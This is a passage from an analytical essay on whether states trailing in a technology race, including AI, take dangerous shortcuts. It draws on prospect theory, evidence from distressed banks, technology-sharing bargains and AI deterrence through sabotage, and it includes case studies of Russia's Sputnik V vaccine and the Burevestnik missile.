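Political leaders might also take risks because of how people react to losses. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as what they have now or feel entitled to. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses.

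In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200, but it offered a 20% chance of losing nothing.

In *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), Rose McDermott applied prospect theory to President Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Jeffrey Taliaferro used it in *Balancing Risks* (2004) to argue that great powers take risks in distant regions to avoid losing power or status, and persist with failing interventions for the same reason. This suggests that a state that has lost its lead in a technology race may gamble to get it back.

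But in prospect theory, a government's willingness to gamble depends on how its state's position compares with the one it expects or thinks it deserves, so the theory doesn't predict that every laggard will gamble. A state that has always trailed may accept its position as normal and treat any progress as a gain. A state whose lead is shrinking may feel that it is losing something and become reckless while still ahead.

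Jack Levy, who reviewed this research in the 1990s, pointed out several difficulties in applying the theory to states. Researchers often can't observe a government's reference point, and if they infer it from a risky decision, they can't use it to explain that decision. The best evidence comes from individuals making simple choices with known probabilities, whereas governments decide in groups, rarely know the probabilities, and can look for other options.

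The theory can also predict caution about disasters. Kahneman and Tversky found that people often give small probabilities too much weight. When people had to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83% chose the certain loss, much as people buy insurance. A political leader who reacted in the same way might give too much weight to a lagging state's small chance of winning, but also to a small chance of disaster.

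The psychological effect may also be weaker than the political one. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates, a loss twice as large felt only about 1.84 times as bad. If victory is the reference point, applying this estimate to the rule for shortcuts raises an enmity of 0.6 to only about 0.64, and the distant laggard still declines the shortcut. In the earlier example, fear of a coup raised it to 0.86. The comparison is rough because the calculation leaves out the weighting of small probabilities and the estimates come from choices about money.

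Evidence that a losing government took a risk usually fits both explanations. Carter had suffered a national humiliation, and he also faced an election that November. Goemans and Fey's model predicts risk-taking when things are going badly and caution when they are going well, but these predictions follow from the need for support, without any assumption about psychology.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying cases where they predict different behaviour. If a state has lost ground but its political leader is secure, prospect theory still predicts risk-taking, while the political explanation doesn't. If a threatened political leader receives a trustworthy offer of safe exile, the political explanation predicts less risk-taking even though the country's losses are the same. A change of government would also help, because a successor whom nobody blames for the failure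 has less personal reason to gamble but may still want to recover the country's old position. Records of private discussions could show whether officials talked about lost national status or their own political survival, though they have good reason not to write down concerns about their survival.

### Banks that had little to lose

Political leaders who face ruin are too few, and their situations too different, for a precise test of whether they gamble to save themselves. Banks provide far more data. The owners of a bank close to failing have a similar reason to gamble, because they keep the profits if a risky investment succeeds, while depositors or the public deposit insurer bear most of the losses if it fails.

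Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 96. If it takes no risk, its owners get nothing. It could instead take a gamble with a 20% chance of raising the assets to 110 and an 80% chance of cutting them to 70. The gamble lowers the assets' average value to 78, but the owners still prefer it because it gives them a 20% chance of keeping 10.

In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020), Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz tested whether American commercial banks behave this way. They used quarterly reports from 15,915 banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014, periods that each included a wave of bank failures. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures: its equity as a share of its assets, and its *Z-score*, which compares its earnings and equity with how much its earnings vary. A low Z-score means an ordinary run of bad results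 could wipe out the bank's equity.

Distress raised these banks' chance of failing within three years by 21.2 percentage points in the first period and 22.6 in the second, when average failure rates were 2.3% and 1.9%. If having little to lose were enough to make an organisation reckless, we would expect many of these banks to have borrowed more and made riskier loans.

On average, distressed banks did the opposite. The table shows how they changed over the following year compared with other banks in the same quarter, after accounting for differences such as size and location. The figures apply outside the worst crisis years.

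| Change over the following year | 1985–1994 | 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | Up about 0.8 percentage points | Up about 0.8 percentage points |
| Total assets | Down 8.3% | Down by a similar amount |
| Dividends | Down 25.5% | Down 30.5% |
| Variability of earnings | Down | Down |

The rise in equity was large relative to the banks' average equity, which was only 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. Distressed banks also made fewer loans, employed fewer people and slightly reduced the interest rates they offered on deposits. Their Z-scores improved, more than doubling in the first period. During the crisis of 2009–2011, banks without government support raised their equity by only about 0.3 percentage points, but this still made them safer.

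Ben-David and colleagues checked whether the result came from looking only at banks that survived the year. Measuring changes over one quarter, when fewer banks had time to fail, gave similar results. Even banks that failed had usually cut their assets and staff beforehand. Their debts rose relative to their equity because they were losing money and most of them couldn't or didn't raise more equity.

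The study measures average behaviour, so some distressed banks may still have gambled. Banks may also have taken risks that don't appear in their accounts, and other pressures may have outweighed the incentive to gamble. The sample covers commercial banks, while the best-known stories of gambling from the 1980s concern savings and loan associations, a separate type of lender that specialised in home mortgages.

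Ben-David and colleagues also review studies that did find gambling. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012) concluded that publicly traded American banks tended to make riskier investments after their share prices slumped, but didn't directly compare distressed banks with others. Baldursson and Portes (2013) found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after the financial turmoil of August 2007. But a study of Italian banks found that about a third of those whose profits had collapsed later recovered, and that these were the banks that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

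The Icelandic case suggests that control matters, since the banks' owners were among those who benefited from the loans. Ben-David and colleagues cite research from several countries in which deposit insurance increased risk-taking at banks with a large controlling shareholder. A ruler who controls the army, the budget and the laboratories may be more like such an owner than like the salaried manager of an ordinary bank.

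### Restraints that banks have and states lack

Bank regulators can restrict a weak bank or take it over while its owners still have something to lose. A 1991 US law required them to act early, and in the years just after, distressed banks rebuilt their equity by over 50% more than before. But distressed banks had been reducing risk before the law too, and the study's overall results hold when the banks that the law directly restricted are excluded. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), Ben-David and colleagues concluded that economic pressures beyond formal regulation also made banks more careful.

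No authority can take over a trailing state in this way. Other governments can threaten sanctions or offer a deal, but they usually can't inspect its laboratories without permission or replace the people in charge.

Customers also restrain banks. Depositors can withdraw uninsured money, and other firms can refuse to deal with a bank that looks reckless. States that depend on foreign investment or allies face some of the same pressure, although the pressure usually acts more slowly on them, and states that are already isolated face less of it.

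A bank also has *franchise value*, meaning the future profits it can earn as long as it keeps its licence and customers. It would lose these profits if it failed, so a bank that might recover has a reason to be careful. A country has even more to protect, since it will still exist after losing a technology race. But its leader may not share in that future. A democratic politician who loses office can hope to return, while a dictator who expects a coup may see no future worth protecting.

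Bank managers may lose their jobs if the bank fails, but they can often find new ones if they keep a reputation for good judgement, whereas a ruler who falls to a coup has no equivalent job to move to. A spectacular gamble could therefore harm a manager's career more than an orderly decline would. Even so, Ben-David and colleagues note that a manager without any profitable projects may choose a risky one as the only chance of keeping the job.

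Bank owners are tempted to gamble partly because they can lose no more than their investment, and the deposit insurer pays for much of the remaining loss. No insurer covers a country's losses in a disaster, so a government is tempted in the same way only if others bear the harm.

The bank results are therefore strong evidence that an organisation with little to lose doesn't automatically gamble, but they can't show how a state would behave without the restraints that banks face. That depends partly on who else has power inside the state. A ruling party or an army that expects to outlast the political leader has a reason to protect its own future by blocking a shortcut that would save only the leader.

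## Reasons for a trailing state to wait, copy or bargain

Officials who want to block a shortcut have a stronger case if the state has an alternative. A trailing state might copy the technology later, learn from the leader's failures, trade restraint for help, or try to slow the leader down. Each option changes a term in the rule for shortcuts, (v − w)e > d(1 − e).

### How waiting changes the decision

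The capable laggard in the first section's table accepted a shortcut at an enmity (e) of 0.6 because the left side, 0.120, exceeded the right side, 0.044. If it could copy the winner's technology a few years after losing, defeat would do it less harm. If copying halves e to 0.3, the left side falls to 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.060 and the right side rises to 0.11 × 0.7 = 0.077, so the laggard declines the shortcut. It has less to gain from winning, and a disaster is worse relative to a defeat from which it can recover.

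A secure nuclear arsenal can lower e in the same way. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to allow a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence. Nobody could test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. A nuclear-armed state could therefore fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion. But this lowers e only if the state's rulers believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible.

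Watching the leader lowers d, because the laggard can learn from the leader's trials which designs fail. Suppose the shortcut carries an 11% risk of disaster now and would carry a 3% risk if the laggard waited, but waiting would cut the laggard's chance of winning from 25% to 22%. At an enmity of 0.6, its expected payoff is −0.494 if it acts now and −0.480 if it waits. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of winning stays above about 20%. The laggard still takes a shortcut in this example, but later and with a better design.

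A regime that fears losing control at home may see a disaster as worse than other governments would. If the harm to it is D instead of 1, the right side of the rule becomes d(D − e), and the capable laggard declines the risk once D passes about 1.7. The same fear can also make a regime accept more risk if its rulers think a victorious rival would undermine them, because that raises e. The fear adds caution only about failures that threaten the rulers' power. They might be strict about an AI system that could help their opponents organise, but lax about a laboratory leak they expected to conceal.

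### The theory of the cautious imitator

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s and 1960s that countries which industrialised late could borrow methods that earlier industrialisers had spent decades developing. A latecomer that bought a proven boiler would also benefit from the corrections engineers had made after earlier boilers exploded. But Gerschenkron was explaining growth, not safety. His theory also gives latecomers a reason to hurry, since he expected backward countries to industrialise in sudden spurts, driven by large banks or the state.

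Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required extensive reorganisation, so few navies adopted them. If an innovation is cheap and easy to absorb, a laggard can expect to copy it soon, which lowers e. Otherwise, the leader's advantage lasts longer, but the laggard can still look for an ally or a countermeasure instead of racing.

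In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) conclude that imitating modern weapons no longer saves time or money, because weapons have become exponentially more complex. They use this to explain why Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, while China, a century later, was struggling to build jet fighters to rival American ones despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. Their conclusion contradicts the general assumption among scholars of international relations that rising powers can close a military gap fairly easily by free riding on the leader's research.

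Their article in The Washington Post illustrates the difficulty with the F-117, an American stealth aircraft whose engineers estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the total cost. China had not mastered the materials and machining needed for powerful, reliable jet engines, in which tiny deviations matter.

If Gilli and Gilli are right, waiting is less attractive than it looks. A laggard that expects copying to succeed only half the time might set e at 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6. The left side of the rule is then 0.090 and the right side about 0.061, so the laggard takes the shortcut instead of waiting.

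Their evidence comes from aircraft. AI differs because a model is a file, and a perfect copy performs as well as the original on the same computers. States far behind can already run open-weight models without stealing anything. The ability to train the next model is harder to copy, because it requires skilled people and a great deal of computing power.

### Copying a capability without learning to use it safely

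Engineers rely on *tacit knowledge*, which is skill they gain through practice and can't fully write down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis explain that very small imperfections in a modern weapon can make the whole system fail, so developers need years of testing and refinement. A trailing state that copies a design without this experience may waste money on a machine that doesn't work, but this may not endanger anyone else.

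The greater danger is a copy that works well enough to use but isn't safe, like the stolen design in the earlier example from Stafford and colleagues' model. Copied AI could create the same problem. A stolen model retains the effects of its safety training, but the thief doesn't get the leader's staff, their monitoring routines or their memory of past failures. The thief might also remove the safety training.

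Copying therefore makes a trailing state more careful if it lowers e by more than it raises v − w, and if the state gets safety knowledge along with the design. Some trailing states buy that knowledge, as China did when it imported reactors along with training. Spies are less likely to obtain it, because they usually steal documents and files.

### Do new nuclear states take care?

Scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether states that acquire nuclear weapons late handle them safely. Kenneth Waltz began the dispute with *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), which argued that more nuclear states might make the world more peaceful. He expected even weak or unpleasant governments to guard their weapons closely, because a mistake could lead to their own destruction. He also thought a few warheads would deter an attack, so a new nuclear state wouldn't need to race to match larger arsenals.

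Scott Sagan replied that military organisations, not states, look after nuclear weapons. They follow routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes, so accidents can happen even when the government badly wants to avoid them. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documented many close calls in the United States. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, on a fence. The alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots were starting to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer stopped them.

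Sagan expected some new nuclear states to do worse on safety. They may develop weapons in secret, which prevents outside criticism, and they may lack money for safety devices or be unable to test their designs. He cited Iraq's unfinished bomb as an example. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations inspector reportedly said he wouldn't want to be nearby if a weapon built to that design fell off a desk.

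In *Less is More* (1997), Jordan Seng argued that minor nuclear states have an advantage because they have fewer weapons to control. A government with a few dozen weapons can keep them at a few sites under people it trusts, without the elaborate systems in which small faults combine. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each weapon in an arsenal of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one such accident in a year would be 63%. For a poor state with 50 weapons, each ten times as likely to have an accident, it would be about 5%. A less careful state could therefore still cause fewer accidents.

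A small arsenal is also easier to destroy in a surprise attack. A government that fears losing all its weapons may spread them out or let local commanders use them. These steps make the weapons more likely to survive, but also more likely to be used by mistake. Peter Feaver, who debated Seng in the same journal, had described this conflict as the "always/never" dilemma, because weapons must always work when the government orders their use and never work otherwise.

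In *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, Narang (2020) notes that regional powers can use cheap controls against unauthorised use, such as requiring several people to act together or fitting simple devices that delay it. He argues that what matters is when a government removes these controls. All nuclear states give up physical control over use at some point, and Narang expects some to do so as a crisis develops, or earlier for some types of weapon than for others.

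Outside accounts have generally described India and Pakistan as keeping most of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which supports Waltz and Seng. But the two states may abandon this practice in the first days of a war, which limits what we can learn from the peacetime record. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) similarly argues that insecurity comes from how states deploy nuclear weapons rather than from their spread.

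No late nuclear state is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion. Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have together held nuclear weapons for about 145 years, counting from roughly when each acquired one. That record is reassuring, but it is too short to rule out a yearly risk of up to about 2% for each state. There is also little systematic evidence on how these states control their weapons. Feaver had few data when he began studying the question in 1992, and Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still found detailed analysis scarce.

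Sagan argues persuasively that we shouldn't assume fear of disaster is enough to prevent one, and Seng shows that a small arsenal can offset poor equipment. Neither argument is mainly about position in a race. Falling behind matters most directly because it leaves a state vulnerable to attack, which gives the state a reason to loosen its controls even when it wants to be careful.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

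If a trailing state lacks safety knowledge, the leader can sometimes provide it. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines when the United States did this with nuclear safety and security technology. The best-known example is the *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In 1962, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton described these locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

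Later decisions varied by country. In the 1990s, American scientists began working with Russian laboratories to protect nuclear material, and continued for years. Exchanges with Chinese laboratories began in the same decade but collapsed amid accusations of espionage, and the United States declined to give China its locks. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan with guards, equipment and training, but again withheld the locks.

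Ding argues that a leader can easily pass on a simple safety idea, while sharing complex technology requires experts from both sides to work together and trust each other. The general idea behind the locks, for example, can be explained in a speech, but Narang notes that modern versions are built into the warhead. Teaching a rival to install one could reveal how the leader's weapons work, and the rival would have to reveal something about its own.

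Sharing lowers d, but it can also encourage a laggard to deploy, as in Stafford and colleagues' results on safer technology. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons might keep more of them assembled and ready. The case for sharing is strongest when the rival has already deployed the technology, because sharing makes its weapons safer and there is less restraint left to weaken.

### Trading one technology for another

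A leader can also ask for something in return for sharing technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the laggard gives up a powerful technology and the leader shares less advanced discoveries. They named the bargain after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

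In the model, two states do research that brings ordinary discoveries and may eventually bring a breakthrough, called transformative AI. Research costs a state 1 per period and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Under a possible bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

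In the main example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and 10% of discoveries at the frontier bring the breakthrough. The winner then gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it. Accidents caused by one state's research reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period.

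The table comes from solving the model for these values. Each payoff is the sum of future gains and losses, which the states discount by 5% per period, and excludes income from existing knowledge. The leader's payoffs apply just after a discovery, when the leader must decide whether to share.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: bargain or race | Leader: share or withhold | Result |
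|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 or 1.7 | 26.8 or 23.7 | Laggard refuses |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 or −4.7 | 26.8 or 26.0 | Bargain holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 or −8.2 | 26.8 or 27.3 | Leader refuses |

The bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. When the gap is small, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to accept. When it is large, the laggard would gladly accept, but the leader no longer fears it enough to share.

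This condition doesn't apply to every race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any bargain, as in the discouragement described earlier. If they are worth a great deal, the states can't reach a bargain however large the gap between them. The Goldilocks effect appears between these cases, when discoveries come quickly, the breakthrough is probably distant and winning matters a lot.

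High stakes can therefore make a bargain possible. If losing lowers a state's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader in the example refuses to share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race. If losing lowers the payoff by 6, the bargain works only at a gap of 3, because the laggard prefers to race at a gap of 2.

Sharing technology can keep the laggard from racing where paying it would fail. If the leader paid in money, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader stopped paying. The laggard could foresee this, so it would race while it still had a chance. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its promise.

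Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their case study. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a text that would only have banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this restraint, so the treaty's effect is hard to isolate.

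Critics question whether the trade reduces danger. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether the arrangements around the agency have done more harm than good. Some of the studies that Stafford and Trager reviewed found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue the bomb. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely, so help may be safer when it comes with a binding promise and inspections.

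AI would be harder to divide into permitted and forbidden parts. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can survive even if the leader can't see the laggard's research, because secret work costs money and an accident may expose it. The bargain survives only if secret research has a low enough chance of winning the race.

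Their model also assumes that knowledge from the leader never causes accidents in the laggard's hands. If tacit knowledge is as important as Gilli and Gilli suggest, the leader would have to send instructors as well as designs. Under the model's assumption, the bargain halves the expected number of accidents in each period, because one state is doing research instead of two. But the leader keeps working towards the breakthrough, so the bargain does not reduce any danger from the leader's own most advanced system.

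### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A trailing state that can't win and won't bargain might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would do this if a rival tried to dominate the world with AI. A state could secretly corrupt the rival's training run, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They called the resulting standoff, in which the threat of such attacks keeps either side from trying to pull decisively ahead, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

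Instead of cutting its own safety, a laggard can sabotage the leader. Suppose that sabotage, like the shortcut, would raise the capable laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 25%, with no risk of an accident but some risk of a war as bad as a disaster. The same rule applies, with d now the chance of war. At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard prefers sabotage to the shortcut if the chance of war is below 11%, and to doing nothing if it is below 30%. A laggard that chooses sabotage may therefore be no more cautious than one that takes the shortcut.

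Deterrence can reduce the total risk if the threat alone is enough to restrain a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas an ordinary race makes both hurry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence requires each side to have clear limits that the other can monitor, the ability to disrupt a project that crosses them, and the will to do it. Security at AI companies would have to keep out criminals and terrorists but be weak enough for a rival government to get in.

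Many critics doubt that governments could meet these conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can't reliably see the progress they are supposed to deter. Chips and data centres are easier to spot than a better algorithm. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that rivals must be able to detect the danger while there is still time to intervene. A state that noticed too late would gain nothing by attacking, so one that wanted to be sure of acting in time might attack too early.

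*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, criticises the proposal and calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply in AI Frontiers, quotes that phrase and answers that stopping a bid for dominance would be self-defence. It adds that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. This makes some sabotage plausible, but routine spying doesn't show that either side would back down when threatened.

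The leader can also respond in ways that undo the benefit. Mueller lists hiding and hardening its facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards such as shared technology. Retaliation is hard to threaten credibly when the leader can't tell who corrupted a training run. Hiding a project protects it but makes its progress harder to see, which may frighten the trailing state into acting sooner.

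*Against racing to AGI* warns that as AI improves, better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile strikes. The trailing state would then have to choose between accepting the leader's victory and starting a war. The threat of sabotage removes the risk of an accident only while both sides hold back. If it fails, the states face the danger of war as well as the race they were trying to prevent.

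## What trailing states have done since the Cold War

Governments that trail in a technology have had many chances to skip precautions since the Cold War, and in three programmes they appear to have done so: Russia's early approval of a Covid-19 vaccine, its nuclear-powered cruise missile, and North Korea's attempt to launch a destroyer. Two Chinese programmes from 2011, in high-speed rail and nuclear power, are useful to compare because the same government ran both. The rule for shortcuts suggests examining how much each state could gain by hurrying (v − w), how bad losing would have been (e), and how much danger the missing precaution added (d).

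### Russia approves a vaccine before the main trial

On 11 August 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was the first country to approve a Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V. The Gamaleya research centre in Moscow had begun testing it on people only 55 days earlier, according to *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V*. Developers usually test a vaccine in three phases. The first two use small groups to look for common side effects and an immune response. Phase 3 gives thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo to find out whether the vaccine prevents disease and whether it causes rarer harms. Russia approved Sputnik V before phase 3 had started, as *Current State of the First COVID-19 Vaccines* points out.

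The evidence at that point was thin. Vlassov (2021) writes in *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race* that the early trial used only young, healthy volunteers from the army, and that only 20 of them received both doses. Even if all 20 had stayed well, a group that small couldn't have ruled out a serious side effect that affects as many as one person in seven.

Russia was only weeks behind its rivals. Pfizer and Moderna both began phase 3 trials in late July, and Gamaleya began its own in September. Russia was unlikely to finish a large trial first, but it could be almost sure of registering a vaccine first, because a government can decide when its own regulator approves one.

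Russia stood to gain mainly prestige and exports. The government named the vaccine after the 1957 satellite and offered it around the world. Coming second would have done Russia little harm, because it could have waited a few months for its own trial or bought a foreign vaccine. But even at low enmity, a shortcut can be worth taking if it makes victory nearly certain. If coming second were only a tenth as bad as a disaster (e = 0.1), a shortcut that raised the chance of being first from 5% to 85% would be worth taking as long as it added less than about a 9% risk of disaster.

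The shortcut was also smaller than the announcement suggested, because Russia still ran the phase 3 trial and began mass vaccination only on 5 December 2020, after the first results. Vlassov reports that an unknown number of people from the Russian "elite" took the risk of being vaccinated much earlier, in April and May, and that Russians heard that staff of the institute and the army had already received the vaccine.

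The timing of the first phase 3 results also suggests a race. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine was 90% effective, based on 94 infections. Two days later, Sputnik V's developers announced 92%, based on 20 infections. The Sputnik trial's public registration hadn't mentioned a plan to analyse the data that early. With about three people vaccinated for every one given the placebo, 20 infections are enough to show that a vaccine works well, but its efficacy could still plausibly be anywhere from roughly 74% to 98%.

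### What the vaccine trial found

Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2021) published the full interim results in The Lancet that February and reported a vaccine efficacy of 91.6%. *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports that, from 21 days after the first dose, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people caught Covid-19 (about one in 935), compared with 62 of 4,902 who received the placebo (one in 79). Serious illnesses of any kind were about as common in the vaccine group (0.3%) as in the placebo group (0.4%), and the investigators attributed none of them to the vaccine. If they were right, a trial of this size rules out serious side effects more common than about one in 5,500.

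Other scientists questioned whether the data were reliable. In *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data*, Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021) complained that the developers hadn't published the full protocol and would share data only with the approval of a "security department". In September 2020, the developers had changed the trial's main measure from infections after the first dose to infections after the second, without explaining why. They also didn't explain why 13,986 people they had screened never entered the trial.

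The most striking criticism was that the reported efficacy varied too little with age, ranging only from 90.0% to 92.7% across five age groups. Each group had, on average, only about three infections among vaccinated people, so one more would have lowered its efficacy by about three percentage points. Even if the vaccine worked equally well at every age, chance alone should have spread the figures more widely. Kyle Sheldrick of the University of New South Wales and his colleagues later estimated that fewer than one trial in 1,000 would produce results this even, Chemistry World reported.

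The Moscow Times (2021) obtained another report on the vaccine, in which scientists found unexplained changes in the number of patients. One of them, the biostatistician André Gillibert, thought some of the errors were probably accidental, though he also saw irregularities. Gillibert and Vlassov both signed Bucci's letter, so these criticisms aren't fully independent. The developers replied that they had met regulators' standards and given The Lancet the complete protocol, and that 51 countries had registered the vaccine.

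These criticisms weaken the trial as evidence, but they don't show that the vaccine failed. Hungary, which used it alongside Western and Chinese vaccines, later found that it gave good protection. More than 60 countries had approved it by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to The Jerusalem Post's *WHO delays review of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine on Ukraine conflict*. The invasion delayed the World Health Organization's assessment.

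The gamble therefore seems to have turned out well medically, but nobody could have known that in August 2020. It may also have reduced public trust in Russia. *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V* cites a poll in which only 34% of Russians were willing to take the vaccine, and suggests the rushed approval as one possible reason. By June 2022, only about half the population had completed a vaccine course. Any harm from the shortcut fell mainly on Russians who caught a disease they could have been vaccinated against.

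Two other facts make it harder to blame Russia's position in the race. China, whose developers had been among the first to begin human trials, had already registered a vaccine for limited use after releasing little trial data, as Vlassov notes. Russia registered two more vaccines, EpiVacCorona and CoviVac, after limited trials, when it had already claimed to be first, so wanting to be first can't explain those decisions. A regulator willing to approve medicines on little evidence would explain all three Russian registrations.

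### A missile with a nuclear reactor inside

In 2018, Putin unveiled the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Russia had begun developing it in December 2001, when the United States was leaving the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles. A reactor contains far more energy than an ordinary cruise missile's fuel, so the Burevestnik could in principle take a very long route around American defences.

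Jake Hecla and R. Scott Kemp of MIT think the missile is too small for a sealed cooling system, so it probably heats air by passing it straight through the reactor. The exhaust would be radioactive, and on a long flight the core would probably corrode and release more radioactive material. More testing could make a crash less likely, but it wouldn't remove this hazard.

The United States worked on a similar engine, Project Pluto, from 1957 to 1964. Engineers ran two reactors at full power on the ground before the government cancelled the project. The missile was expensive and provocative, and it would have spread radioactive material. Intercontinental ballistic missiles could do the same job better. Because American officials gave up little by stopping, the decision doesn't prove that they were more cautious than Russian officials are now.

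Russia also has intercontinental missiles, and it isn't behind the United States in their number or quality. It trails mainly in missile defence, but the United States has only a few dozen interceptors for long-range missiles, while Russia has well over a thousand strategic warheads ready for use. The Burevestnik therefore adds little to Russia's present ability to retaliate. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists has pointed out that it is as vulnerable as any other cruise missile, and that a longer flight gives an enemy more time to track it.

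Russian officials may have been thinking about stronger future defences. If they believed that losing the ability to retaliate would be almost as bad as a nuclear disaster, e would be close to 1 and, under the rule, even a small gain would justify a dangerous weapon. Prestige or the interests of the weapons laboratories could also have kept the project going. Public evidence isn't enough to separate these motives.

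The test record is poor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, counted at least 13 tests between 2016 and 2024, with two partial successes. In November 2017, a missile crashed into the Barents Sea after two minutes. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five specialists and released radioactivity.

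Accounts of the explosion differ. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said its staff had been testing an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled rocket engine. An American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a Burevestnik, which had been on the seabed since a failed test early the previous year. Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, thought another weapon was probably responsible. A Russian envoy linked the accident to weapons that Russia had begun developing in response to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty.

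None of these accounts establishes whether the crew skipped any precautions. The government's reaction is clearer evidence of its willingness to accept risk. That November, Putin gave posthumous awards to the dead specialists' families and said that Russia would perfect the weapon "regardless of anything".

General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, announced that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but the distance and duration are Russian claims. Norway's monitors initially detected no increase in radiation.

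The known deaths so far have been Russian, so the risk is mostly private, though a long flight or a crash abroad could harm other countries. But the programme began nearly 24 years before this test, so it doesn't look rushed. The Burevestnik is better evidence that a state will keep a dangerous design for its performance, and Russia did so while roughly level with its rival in nuclear weapons.

### A destroyer capsizes at its launch

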